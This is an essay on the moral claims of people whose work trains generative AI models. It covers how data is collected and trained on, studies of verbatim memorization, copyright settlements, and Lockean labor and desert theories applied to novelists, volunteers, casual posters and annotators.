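# What creators are owed when AI is trained on their work

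## What creators contribute to an AI model, and what they might claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that generate text, images, code or music depend on work that people made first. A developer trains such a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters so that it better predicts a very large collection of this work. The final parameters, called weights, are what the developer owns and runs. The people whose work went into the collection are the model's data creators. Most of them never gave permission and were not paid.

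Many creators object to AI being trained on their work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. Courts will settle what the law gives these creators, but developers or the public may morally owe them more or less than that. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have approached the moral question through creators' labor, what creators deserve, their bond with their works, the need to keep people creating, and the idea that knowledge is a common inheritance. Each approach makes assumptions about what creators contribute to a model, and many of these assumptions misdescribe how the model uses their work.

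### How a work gets into a model

Most text models begin with the web. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page, saving copies of what they find. Common Crawl, a non-profit organization, publishes such copies in bulk, and developers download them. What happens next is usually hidden, because commercial services do not disclose their training data, as Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released its Olmo 3 models together with all the data behind them, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step.

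The team started from 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters removed 84.6% of them, including spam, adult pages, pages that were too short or too long, and anything not in English. The team then removed exact copies, followed by near-copies and repeated boilerplate, which left 9.7 billion documents. A small program scored each one for quality. In the final mix, the team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The mix contained about 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic papers in PDF form about 14%, and program code about 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

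Other developers work in much the same way on a larger scale. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens, including web pages collected up to October 2025, and the three big web datasets in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) all derive from Common Crawl. Books have often come from less reputable sources. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks, was used to train several well-known models. Crawlers also gather images along with the text that describes them. One common dataset, LAION-5B, holds nearly five billion such pairs, according to *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024).

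Pretraining comes next. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. After "The dog barked at the", a decent model gives "cat" a higher probability than "moon". The program takes the probability *p* that the model gave the token that actually came next and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers −log *p*. Then it moves on to the next token. Pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips for the larger Olmo 3 model. Each document affects the model only through the small shifts it causes, on top of the shifts from billions of others, and the program never files the document itself away inside the model.

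A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but is poor at answering questions, so developers train it further. They have commonly paid annotators to write good answers to sample questions and to choose the better of two model answers. More training then adjusts the weights to favor the answers the annotators preferred. Much of this work is now automated. Olmo 3's later training stages rely heavily on synthetic examples, which are text generated by other models. Some of that text is still based on people's writing. In the 100 billion tokens the team used right after pretraining, 5.9% were question-and-answer items built from Reddit, a discussion site, and 3% were items built from Wikipedia. A forum comment can therefore affect the weights in a reworded form that no text search would match to its writer.

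### The copy in the dataset and the trace in the weights

People often confuse what a training dataset contains with what the model's weights contain. To train a model, a developer has to make a dataset, which contains whole works copied word for word. Lemley and Cooper point out that the companies concede this in court and defend it as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying of protected works without permission. The contents of the weights are much harder to describe.

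AI models mostly contain statistical patterns. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said in 2022 that it had compressed 100 terabytes of data, two billion images, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, about enough to store a letter or two of plain text. The file is too small to hold all those pictures, and its contents are closer to a summary of how pictures in general look.

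But a summary can keep some parts in full. Researchers say a model has memorized a passage when training has made one continuation so probable that the model can reproduce it word for word, or nearly so. Getting the passage back out is called extraction. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization book by book. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, half picked at random and half chosen to include famous titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing. They slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

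The probability that a model reproduces a 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the probability reached 0.1%, which almost never happens with text the model has not seen. As a check, they ran the test on a novel published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

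Most models had memorized very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, could reproduce passages covering about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from other companies reached 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*, so memorization depends on the developer's choices as well as the book. Prompted with the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and helped over the chapter breaks by a little code, the Meta model generated nearly all of *Harry Potter*, some 300 pages, almost without error. But coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, a novelist who sued Meta, was below 0.4% in every model.

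These numbers contradict both some plaintiffs' description of a model as a machine full of copies and the view that models contain no copies at all. Models seem to memorize famous books more, probably because excerpts from them appear all over the web. Basing creators' claims on what the weights reproduce would therefore be morally awkward, because J. K. Rowling would have a strong claim and Kadrey almost none, although the dataset contained both of their books in full.

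Verbatim copying may be rare in ordinary use. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted three fully open models with ordinary sentences and searched the entire training data for matches. At most 0.03% of the outputs were verbatim training text of 50 tokens or longer, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt at all, the models often reproduced as much as they did under deliberate extraction, but most of that was licenses, code and templates that appear on thousands of sites. Higher figures may depend on how matches are counted. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes a paper which reported that commercial models, after some extra training, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That paper's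 main measure counted any run of five matching words, which can occur by chance; the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper still accepts that some commercial models have memorized large amounts of copyrighted text.

### Ideas, expression and goods that do not run out

Copyright protects expression, the particular form of a work, such as its sentences, drawings or melody, but leaves ideas, facts and style free for everyone. Anyone may write about a boy at a school for wizards, but only Rowling and those she permits may publish her chapters. The dataset copies expression in full. The weights mostly retain what copyright leaves free, such as facts, turns of style and the ways stories tend to go, but they also retain expression where they have memorized a passage.

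It is less clear whether creators' moral claims are also limited to expression, as copyright is. A reporter may spend a year establishing a fact that copyright lets every rival repeat the next morning. An illustrator's style may be the most personal part of her work and what clients pay for, but the law does not reserve it to her. People who base creators' claims on effort or personality will find it odd to protect only expression, while those who think culture depends on free borrowing will want protection to stay as it is or become narrower.

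A poem is a non-rival good, because one person can read it without leaving less for others, whereas someone who eats a loaf of bread does leave less. Goetze, who thinks that AI image generators steal artists' labor, grants that they commit no heist in the literal sense, because the artist still has the original. Since she still has her work, a creator who objects to training has to claim that the use itself wronged her, that she should have had part of what came of it, or that she lost something else because of it.

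A poem is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves it available to others. Readers' attention and money are rival, though, so a creator can lose them to a chatbot. Wührl and colleagues cite reports that fewer people visit original sources when a chatbot has already answered their question. An annotator's work is also rival, because an hour spent rating answers can't be spent on anything else.

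### Five things a creator might ask for

A moral claim is something other people owe a person, whether or not a court would enforce it. The largest legal payment so far shows how much a moral claim can differ from a legal right. In July 2026 a US judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic, an AI company, will pay $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, about $3,000 each, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Another judge had earlier found that training on books was lawful but that downloading them from pirate sites was not. The money is for the way the company got the books, and on that reasoning a developer that had bought a copy of each would owe their authors nothing further for the training. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reported that some authors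 found the sum small compared with the threat they see in AI. Their complaint is mainly about the training and its consequences, which the settlement barely addresses.

People who say "compensation" or "consent" may mean very different things, so it helps to be exact about what a creator is asking for.

A *veto claim* is a claim that nobody may use the work without permission. An illustrator who would refuse permission at any price is making one, and no payment would satisfy it.

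A *payment claim* is a claim to money for the use of a work. It is weaker than a claim to consent, because the developer can use the work as long as it pays. The Anthropic settlement is a payment in this sense, though for piracy rather than training.

A *share claim* is a claim to a continuing part of the model's earnings or ownership. Unlike a fixed payment of $3,000, a share is worth more if the company succeeds and less if it fails.

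A *credit claim* is a claim to be named as a source, or not to have one's views or work misrepresented. A scholar has a credit claim when a chatbot repeats their explanation without naming them, and so does a journalist when a chatbot attributes to her a sentence she never wrote.

A *voice claim* is a claim to a say in how people build and use AI. Unlike a veto, it can be met even if the person making it loses the argument. It can also cover decisions unrelated to her own work.

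Payment, credit and consent are separate claims, and a creator may get one without the others. Wührl and colleagues observe that creators work for money, for reputation and for personal reasons such as adding to public knowledge, and that the mixture varies even among travel bloggers. A blanket license fee may satisfy those who want money, even if no one traces how each text affected the model. It doesn't help a blogger become known as an expert, because readers need to see the blogger's name. Some publishers have also licensed their authors' work to AI companies without asking the authors, so a developer can pay for a work and have permission to use it without the author's consent.

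### Four creators

A theory of what creators can claim has to work for people in quite different positions. Four of them cover most of the ground.

The **novelist** spent three years on a book and lives partly on its sales. A developer took the book from a pirate library and trained a model on it without her consent. She may have received a few thousand dollars in a settlement. Unless she is very famous, the model probably reproduces almost none of her sentences, but it can now write passable fiction in her genre. When people think about AI training, most have a case like hers in mind, and she could naturally claim both a veto over the training and payment for it.

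The **volunteer** wrote encyclopedia articles and answered strangers' questions on a programming forum. He published all of it under an open license, which lets anyone copy and reuse the text, even for profit, usually on condition that they name the source. So he has already agreed to copying, and he never wanted to be paid. But he did ask for credit, and a model's answers generally come without it. His work is a small share of the training data, though developers who use Wikipedia again in a later stage of training evidently think it is more valuable than its size suggests.

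The **casual poster** left comments under other people's videos and posted photos of her family, and she did not think of this as work. She clicked through terms of service that may allow the platform to license her posts to AI companies or train its own models on them. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that this arrangement is no real solution. Any one of her comments has no detectable effect, but the comments of millions of people add up. The training data described in *OLMo* (2024), the paper on an earlier Allen Institute model, contained over twenty times as many tokens from Reddit as from Wikipedia. If her photos show her children, she may care about something other than money.

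The **paid annotator** spent months comparing model answers for an hourly wage, under a contract he signed knowing what the work was for. He produced no book or photograph, but his thousands of judgments about which answer was better helped turn a text predictor into something people would pay to use. If consent and a wage settle what he is owed, he has no further claim. If they don't, because the wage was poor or because nobody could have guessed what the model would earn, he may have a better case for a share than a novelist whose books were used in training.

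## Labor as a source of property

The simplest reason to think creators are owed something is that they did the work. A farmer who clears a field and plants it seems entitled to the crop, and many people think a novelist is entitled to her novel in the same way. The best-known defense of this idea is chapter V of the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke wanted to explain how anyone could come to own part of a world that originally belonged to everyone.

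1. God gave the earth and everything that grows on it to all people in common, for them to use.
2. Nobody can use an apple or a field without some way of making it their own. An apple that feeds one person can't feed another.
3. Every person owns their own body.
4. Each person therefore owns the labor of that body.
5. Someone who picks an apple or plows a field mixes their labor with it, and so joins something they own to something that was common.
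6. Nobody else has a right to that labor, so nobody else has a right to the thing it is now part of. The apple or the field becomes the laborer's property.
7. This holds only where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

Locke argues that the laborer doesn't need anyone's permission, because people would have starved while waiting for all mankind to agree. He illustrates the proviso with a man who takes a long drink from a river, which gives nobody grounds to complain because a whole river of the same water is left. He also forbids waste, so a person who gathers more fruit than he can use before it rots has taken other people's share. Poems and photographs don't rot, so the rule against waste matters little for them.

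Locke was writing about land, fruit and game, and he probably didn't mean the argument to cover books. Chatterjee (2022), in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons*, notes that Locke's 1694 memorandum on the licensing of printing never connects his theory of property with authors' rights, and that it objects to exclusive rights in books that have been in print for fifty years. Others made the connection later. A century after Locke, the French writer Denis Diderot argued that a person who doesn't own his thoughts can't own anything. Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, notes that the US Supreme Court cited Locke in 1984 when it held that intangible products of labor can be property. Hughes (1988), in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*, argues that the theory has fewer problems with works of the mind than with physical things. The proviso,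 for example, is easier to satisfy, since a new poem leaves everyone else as able to write poems as before.

Applying Locke's argument to creative work requires an equivalent of the wild apples. Goetze suggests language, concepts, stories and artistic techniques, which nobody can own but anybody can work on. A novelist takes some of this material, labors on it, and owns the resulting novel.

### The stolen grain

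Goetze builds the case against AI developers on the idea that labor is a source of property. The argument started with an analogy posted online by a digital artist, who compared developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat without asking and then deliver it to bakers. The farmer grew the wheat and got nothing for it, but defenders of AI say customers should buy whichever loaf is better.

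Goetze imagines a thief who steals grain from a farmer and bakes a cake with it. The thief worked to make the cake, but he has no right to it because he had no right to the grain. Goetze argues that artists likewise own their works because they labored to make them, so developers who collect billions of those works from the web have no right to use them to build a model. He distinguishes this from Karl Marx's complaint that employers pay workers less than their labor is worth. Artists own their tools and don't sell their labor to AI developers, who instead take the finished works.

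If the argument works, it supports a veto claim, since a thief can't make things right by leaving money for grain that the farmer refused to sell. Goetze applies it beyond pictures, to chatbots, coding assistants and every other generative model whose developers gathered people's work without permission. But it assumes that labor makes creators the owners of their works, that training takes those works in the way a thief takes grain, and that a developer's title to a model depends on its title to the data. Critics have given reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

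### Tomato juice in the sea

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defended private property but found it puzzling that mixing labor with a thing should make someone its owner. He asked whether someone who pours her can of tomato juice into the sea, so that its molecules spread evenly through the water, comes to own the sea or has wasted her juice. Nozick also asked why labor should entitle someone to the whole object and not just the value that the labor added. He thought nobody had worked out a coherent way of owning added value alone.

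The objection does little to weaken a novelist's claim to own her novel. It concerns labor mixed with something that already exists, like juice poured into the sea, whereas the novelist created the novel. *Lockean Property and Literary Works* (Peterson 2008) therefore relies on a different idea in Locke, that makers have a right to what they make. That right doesn't depend on mixing labor with things.

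The objection is much more serious when a creator claims to own part of a model. Her book was one document among billions, and training spread its influence thinly across the weights. Nozick would ask why she hasn't just lost what she contributed, like someone who pours juice into the sea. The best reply is that nobody made the sea by pouring juice into it, whereas people's works supplied most of what the model learned. If millions of people's juice filled a tank, it would be strange to say that they had all wasted it and that everything belonged to whoever built the tank. That reply supports a claim by creators as a group, but it doesn't show which part of the model any one of them owns.

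### Moore's defense

The philosopher Adam Moore offers one of the fullest current defenses of intellectual property on Lockean lines, most recently in a 2026 book, *Intellectual Property: Moral and Legal Foundations*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* explains his basic argument with an example. After weeks of failed attempts, Ginger invents an excellent recipe for spicy noodles and keeps it in her head. Her effort gives her a provisional claim to control the recipe, as a student's work gives him a claim to a grade. That claim becomes a property right if her control leaves no one worse off than they were just before she invented the recipe. Her control meets this condition, since her neighbor Fred can eat something else or invent his own recipe. The 2026 book also offers a newer Lockean argument, which starts from self-defense, investment and labor.

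The argument from Ginger avoids Nozick's puzzle because nobody has to mix labor with anything. Peterson finds a different problem. If Ginger may control the recipe because her control harms nobody, the same reasoning can justify taking that control away. Giving everyone the recipe would benefit many people, and they could compensate Ginger for any loss, so nobody would be worse off. The absence of harm therefore can't explain why Ginger may refuse to share. Only her original claim from effort can, and Moore's argument assumes that effort earns control, when it might earn only a reward.

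The same problem arises with AI training. A developer that paid a novelist as much as the training cost her would leave her no worse off, so Moore's no-harm test would give her no reason to refuse. She would need a separate argument for a veto. Breakey (2010) doubts that there is one strong enough to extend current rights. In *Natural Intellectual Property Rights*, he surveys natural rights theories from classical liberalism to left-libertarianism and concludes that none of them coherently supports stronger intellectual property.

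### Whether ideas need owners

Seana Shiffrin, a legal philosopher, made the most influential objection in 2001, and Chatterjee reconstructs it in detail. Locke introduced private ownership because people can't eat an apple or farm a field that everyone is using at once, not because he thought it was good in itself. Many people can read a poem at once, and they get more out of it if nobody shuts them out. Locke's reason for letting people take things out of common ownership therefore doesn't apply to poems, or to ideas generally.

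Shiffrin compares a new way of expressing an idea to a new path up a mountain whose peak belongs to everyone. The person who cut the path may fairly charge for the work, but it is harder to see why she should be able to close it or set a toll so high that people stop climbing. Shiffrin also doubts that owning oneself means controlling what one has let go, since a person who cuts off her hair and throws it onto a public beach can hardly forbid passersby to touch it.

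Chatterjee replies that copyright takes nothing out of the common stock, so it doesn't need the justification that Locke demanded for taking. Copyright leaves ideas and facts free. It also allows independent creation, so someone who happens to write the same poem without copying it has done nothing wrong. The American judge Learned Hand said that a man who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but by some magic composed it afresh would be an author too. A copyright holder owns only her own making of the work, which wasn't in the common stock before she made it. Chatterjee adds that Locke's starting point, people's ownership of their bodies and labor, doesn't involve taking anything from the commons either.

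This is a good answer to Shiffrin, but it gives creators less protection against AI than they might hope. Chatterjee agrees that an author's claim weakens once a work has spread widely, because people who have read it can no longer create it independently and may do valuable work by building on it. Chatterjee would even abolish an author's exclusive right to make adaptations. Most training data was public before any developer collected it. On this view, a writer has a strong complaint against a developer who obtains her diary or an unpublished manuscript, or a pirate who reproduces her published book. Her complaint is weaker against someone who turns the book into something very different, as developers say they do.

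Shiffrin, the leading critic of Lockean intellectual property, argues against a creator's power to refuse others the use of her work, but leaves room for a claim to payment. In her example, someone who builds a path can still charge for the work.

### What the farmer loses

Kinsella (2026), a libertarian lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Intellectual Property* that property rights exist so that people can use scarce things peacefully. He sees a decisive difference between stealing a farmer's grain, which leaves the farmer with less, and copying a novel, which doesn't make it scarce because the novelist still has the book.

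Goetze replies that theft is essentially the use of someone's property without their consent. Whether posting a picture online already implies consent depends on the norms for sharing art. But the reply changes the analogy. The story of the stolen grain is persuasive partly because the farmer ends up poorer, and training causes no such loss. A closer analogy would be someone who copies the farmer's wheat with a machine, leaves every stalk standing, and bakes with the copies. The farmer might still object that nobody asked him, or that the extra bread will drive down the price of his wheat. These complaints about consent and competition are reasonable, but they don't depend on his losing any grain.

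Moore answers the argument from scarcity differently. He points out that many people can also use medical records, bank details and private thoughts at once, yet nobody concludes that everyone should have access to them. This shows that something isn't free for all just because many people can use it at once. But his examples are all things that hurt people when they get out. A published novel isn't like that, though the casual poster's photos of her children may be.

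Locke gives creators some support. He says that a man who meddles with land someone else has improved wants "the benefit of another's Pains, which he had no right to". That sounds like a description of AI training. But Locke's meddler also takes the farmer's field, and people often benefit from the work of others without wronging them. For example, a café next to a popular theater sells more coffee because of the actors but owes them nothing.

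### Developers work too

If labor creates property, developers can make the same argument as creators. Filtering the data and training the model is also hard work, so by that reasoning the weights should belong to the people who did it.

Locke's chapter has been useful to people who take things as well as to people who make them. It describes uncultivated America as waste land, open to anyone willing to farm it, and Goetze explicitly sets aside the parts of the theory that supported taking land from Indigenous peoples. A developer who sees the open web as idle raw material is reasoning similarly. But labor gives people property only in things that nobody already owned, so plowing a neighbor's field doesn't make it yours, and baking a cake with a neighbor's grain doesn't give you clear title to the cake.

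If a baker steals one egg from a farmer and buys the other ingredients for a cake, he owes the farmer for the egg, and perhaps something extra for the theft, but few people would say the farmer owns the cake. Locke himself listed the people whose labor goes into a loaf of bread, from the plowman, the thresher and the baker to those who dug the iron for the plow, felled the timber and built the ships. He was arguing that labor accounts for at least nine-tenths of the value of the things we use, and he didn't conclude that iron miners own part of every loaf. In a normal economy, the miner has sold his iron, but most data creators never sold anything to a developer. The natural remedy on this comparison is to pay them what they would have been paid.

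Kreuder (2023), in *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, goes further and argues for joint ownership, because neither the programmers nor the people whose works trained the model could have produced its output alone. This applies Locke more naturally than giving everything to one side, but it doesn't settle how large each group's share is. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) raises the same difficulty when it asks whether the labor in an AI-generated picture is the user's, the engineers' or that of the countless people whose images were in the training data. It argues that a right based on labor should cover only what a person created. By that standard, creators own their works and developers own whatever they added. Nobody has a clear claim to the statistical patterns that come from combining the two, and Nozick's doubt about owning added value applies to both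 groups.

### Owning a work and owning what it teaches

Authors own what they wrote, but they don't own everything a reader can learn from it. Someone who learns to cook from a cookbook, for example, owes its author the price of the book but not a share of the restaurant she later opens.

This distinction is a serious problem for the stolen-grain argument, because Goetze agrees that nobody owns ideas, artistic principles or language. Apart from memorized passages, a model mostly retains things like these. The weights therefore contain little that the novelist ever owned, unlike the cake, which contains the farmer's grain. A British court took a similar view of the image generator Stable Diffusion in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the court held that the weights weren't infringing copies because the model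 neither stores nor reproduces the training images.

The best reply for creators is that a developer has to copy a whole book into a dataset before learning from it, so the wrong comes before the learning. In the ruling against Anthropic, the court drew a similar line between the training and the way the company got its books. Creators are owed something for a wrong at the copying stage, but the debt is limited, just as a passenger who sneaks onto a train owes the fare and perhaps a fine, but not part of the salary from the job he was traveling to.

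Moore wants protection to reach further than copyright does. In an interview for *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (Schwartz, 2026), he predicted that the fight over AI will end up being about "look and feel", the recognizable manner of a person's work. A model trained on all of someone's emails and papers could write as they would without breaking copyright law. Ginger's recipe is also an idea, so Moore's Lockean argument was never limited to expression.

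But Ginger kept her recipe secret, while anyone who sees an illustrator's pictures can see her style. If labor made that style her property, every student who learned to draw by imitating her would also be taking it. Goetze tries to avoid this conclusion by appealing to sharing norms and to the speed and scale of AI. Those may be good reasons to treat developers differently from students, but they aren't reasons about labor, so a theory based on labor alone can't justify the distinction.

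### When the market shrinks

Every novel and photograph is still there after a model trains on it. Developers have therefore taken nothing by Locke's river test, under which a man's drinking injures no one who has the whole river left. But training may shrink the market for creators' work. *Dream machine* (2026) reports the argument that models trained on creators' unpaid labor will eventually replace those creators, moving wealth from many working people to a few technology companies and their shareholders. It is unclear whether this would breach Locke's proviso that enough, and as good, be left for others.

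Nozick distinguished two ways in which one person's taking something can hurt others. They may lose the chance to acquire something, or they may no longer be able to use freely what they used before. His proviso covers only the loss of free use. He said it doesn't protect a seller from a competitor who takes materials, makes the same product and enters the market. He also imagined a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher doesn't breach the proviso, because others can still get the chemicals.

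Creators can point out that nobody owned the chemicals, while developers build their competing product out of the creators' own work. That difference is real, but it concerns ownership, which the proviso doesn't settle. If developers wronged novelists by taking their books, lost sales make the wrong worse; otherwise they are ordinary competition.

A stricter proviso has its own problems. Moore's test rules out any acquisition that leaves someone's well-being lower than it was just before. Taken literally, this would stop a developer from owning its weights if the model reduced novelists' income, but it would also stop a novelist from owning a book that drew readers away from her rivals. To protect human authors, Moore has to exclude ordinary competition, and developers can then use the same exclusion. A looser reading doesn't help creators either. *Some Problems in Locke's Theory of Private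 Property* argues that Nozick's talk of making people worse off is too subjective and that Locke's own standard was more objective. If the standard is what remains for others to use, training passes easily.

Goetze agrees that the proviso doesn't apply directly, but draws a broader lesson about fairness from it. AI companies fail to leave enough for others by "suffocating the competition", which makes artists, who are often badly paid already, worse off while large companies gain. Goetze relies on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities in income and opportunity are fair only if they benefit the people who have least. This is a strong argument for helping artists, but it would apply equally to a model trained only on licensed pictures or on paintings whose copyright has expired, if that model put as many artists out of work. It gives displaced workers a claim whether or not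 anyone trained on their work, so it can't be the basis for what data creators are owed as owners.

The proviso could still matter if fewer people made new work as a result. Part of Locke's defense of enclosing land was that it increases "the common stock of mankind", because ten farmed acres can feed as many people as a hundred wild ones. A developer could make a similar argument for a useful model, but not if the model greatly reduced the supply of new books and pictures. Even then, Nozick would let the developer keep what it had taken as long as it compensated the people it made worse off.

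### What labor gives the four creators

The novelist has the best claim of the four. She made her book, and the developer copied it from a pirate library. She is owed at least payment for the copy, and if Goetze is right that theft is use without consent, she was entitled to refuse. Her labor doesn't earn her a share of the model, because most of what the model kept was never hers. It doesn't obviously earn her credit either. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) observes that Lockean theory supports consent and compensation but doesn't consider credit.

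The volunteer has another argument for being credited. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that an open license binds other people only if the person who grants it owned the work. His labor made him the owner of his articles, so a developer that ignores his condition about credit is using them without permission. He gave up any claim to payment. He might add that, according to Locke, land that people had agreed to keep in common differed from wilderness because nobody could fence off part of it without the other commoners' consent. An encyclopedia written by volunteers looks more like that common land than like wilderness. But training on the encyclopedia doesn't fence off any of it, since it stays open to everyone.

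Locke sets no minimum amount of effort for ownership. Picking up an acorn is enough, so a casual poster owns her comments just as a novelist owns her book. But she accepted terms that may let the platform license them, and any payment for one comment would be close to zero. Shiffrin's example of hair on the beach also fits a comment left under a stranger's video fairly well. The poster has a stronger complaint about the photos of her children, and it has little to do with the work of taking them.

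The annotator worked more directly on the model than any of the others, but Locke's theory gives him the weakest claim to own it. Locke held that the turf a servant cuts belongs to the master. On this view, someone who sells his labor also sells what it produces, so the annotator's ownership claim ended when he was paid. If his wage was too low for what he contributed, he has to argue that he deserved more, not that he owns part of the model.

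## Deserving a reward for work

A worker who says his wage was too low is usually making a claim about desert, which is what a person merits because of something they did. What a person deserves can differ from what they own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a wealthy man who leaves his whole fortune to a cruel grandchild with plenty of money, and nothing to a kind one with very little. The law entitles the cruel grandchild to the fortune, but the kind one deserves it more. Similarly, a novelist who owns no part of a model might still deserve something for writing what the model learned from.

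A complete desert claim names who deserves something, what they deserve, from whom, and on what basis. "Artists deserve compensation" leaves out who should pay and on what basis. The money could come from developers, from the people who use their models, or from taxpayers. The basis matters more, because the amount depends on it. If an illustrator deserves payment for her effort, she should get more for a picture that took a year than for one that took an afternoon. If she deserves it for her contribution to the model, she may not deserve much for either picture.

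People can also deserve something because they were injured. Diners who get sick from a careless restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, although they did nothing to earn it. A novelist whose book a company pirated may deserve compensation in this sense, even if the book had no effect on the model. It is harder to show that she deserves a reward for useful work.

### The labor-desert principle

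Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, a 19th-century French critic of property, asked why he should reward people for labor he hadn't requested. Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable* similarly argues that the worthiness of someone's labor doesn't explain why others have duties toward her.

Becker (1993), in *Deserving to Own Intellectual Property*, answers Proudhon by appealing to reciprocity. He holds that a person who benefits the public by doing something permissible but not required deserves a fitting and proportional benefit in return. On this principle, labor that leaves others worse off, or makes no difference to them, deserves no reward. The reward also can't burden the public so much that it cancels the benefit. Someone who had a duty to do the work and did no more than it required has completed an exchange, and can't start a new one by asking for a reward.

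A return is fitting if the person who receives it can accept it as good. If someone cooks you a delicious meal, a dinner that her religion forbids her to eat is not a fitting return. A return is proportional if it demands no greater sacrifice than the original work did. Becker imagines a middle-class adult who gives a child a bicycle. The child gains enormously but doesn't owe the adult a luxury car.

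Creators therefore can't use a developer's revenue to calculate what they deserve. But Becker's rule also takes into account how much the giver sacrifices to make a return. Three thousand dollars is a trivial sum to a company worth billions, while the novelist gave up three years, so the rule allows for a larger payment. The rule is harder to apply to a whole dataset, because a company that paid generously for every document might have no money left.

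Munzer (1991), in *The Acquisition of Property Rights*, defends a similar principle but pays more attention to intentions. In the standard case, a worker deserves a reward only if she produces something good and does so with an appropriate aim. Munzer imagines a medical researcher who sets out to cure cancer and finds a cure for diabetes instead, and he doubts that her good intention is connected to the good result in the right way. He also imagines a clumsy man who bumps into an escaped prisoner and knocks him unconscious. If the police had offered a reward, the man might have a right to it, but it would be odd to say he deserved it.

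Hardly any data creators wrote, drew or posted in order to train a model, so the same doubt applies to them. The best reply is that developers often want a work for the qualities its author tried to give it, as the Olmo 3 team's filtering for quality suggests. If a novelist worked hard to write good sentences, her usefulness to developers is no accident, even if she never imagined this use. Proudhon's question is also less troublesome here than usual, because developers sent programs to collect the works rather than receiving them unasked.

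Neither Becker nor Munzer thinks that deserving a reward is enough to establish ownership. For Becker, desert clearly supports property rights only if a fully informed worker would accept nothing else and the rights don't demand a disproportionate sacrifice from others. He also holds that a reward owed in one case is owed in all similar cases. A developer that licenses a large publisher's novels but trains on self-published ones for free would violate that principle. Munzer (1990), in *Labor and desert*, ranks desert below two other principles for justifying private property, one of utility and efficiency and one of justice and equality.

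### The last person to lift the car

The philosopher Edwin Hettinger raised the best-known objections to this kind of argument in his 1989 article *Justifying Intellectual Property*. He argued that inventors and writers depend so heavily on earlier thinkers that much of the value of their products comes from other people. He compared a creator to the last person needed to lift a car, who shouldn't get all the credit for lifting it.

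A novelist deserves less for her work because she inherited her language and her genre. The same reasoning reduces what an AI developer deserves at least as much, because it built on the work of novelists and encyclopedia writers and on decades of published machine learning research. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes a similar case by the philosopher Michael Boylan. One person receives a puzzle that is 80% complete and finishes it, while another starts from nothing and completes 80%. People tend to credit the one who finished, although he did a quarter as much.

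The Acton Institute (2007), which promotes free markets, replies to Hettinger that earlier contributors could in principle get their due through transactions between willing buyers and sellers. This is a reasonable defense of a novelist who bought the books she learned from, but a poor one of a developer that took its training books from a pirate library, because the transactions that were supposed to reward the earlier contributors never happened.

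Hettinger's other objection is that property may be the wrong reward. He borrowed Becker's example of parents, who work hard to raise their children, though nobody thinks they deserve to own them. Workers can deserve other rewards, such as wages, praise, gratitude or public support. Hettinger thought a reward should depend on how hard a person tried, the risks she chose to take and the worth of her goal, and not on market value, which depends partly on luck, such as whether a film star happens to mention her book.

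Measuring by effort would avoid favoring Rowling over Kadrey just because models memorized more of her book. But effort can't be the only measure. By Becker's test, the public owes nothing to someone who spends ten years writing a novel that nobody wants to read.

### Whether anyone deserves anything

John Rawls cast doubt on the idea that people deserve rewards for their work. Nobody deserves to be born talented or into a family that encourages reading. Rawls thought that even the character that lets someone work hard depends largely on a fortunate upbringing. If so, a novelist's success rests on advantages she did nothing to deserve, and it is unclear how she can deserve the income that comes from them.

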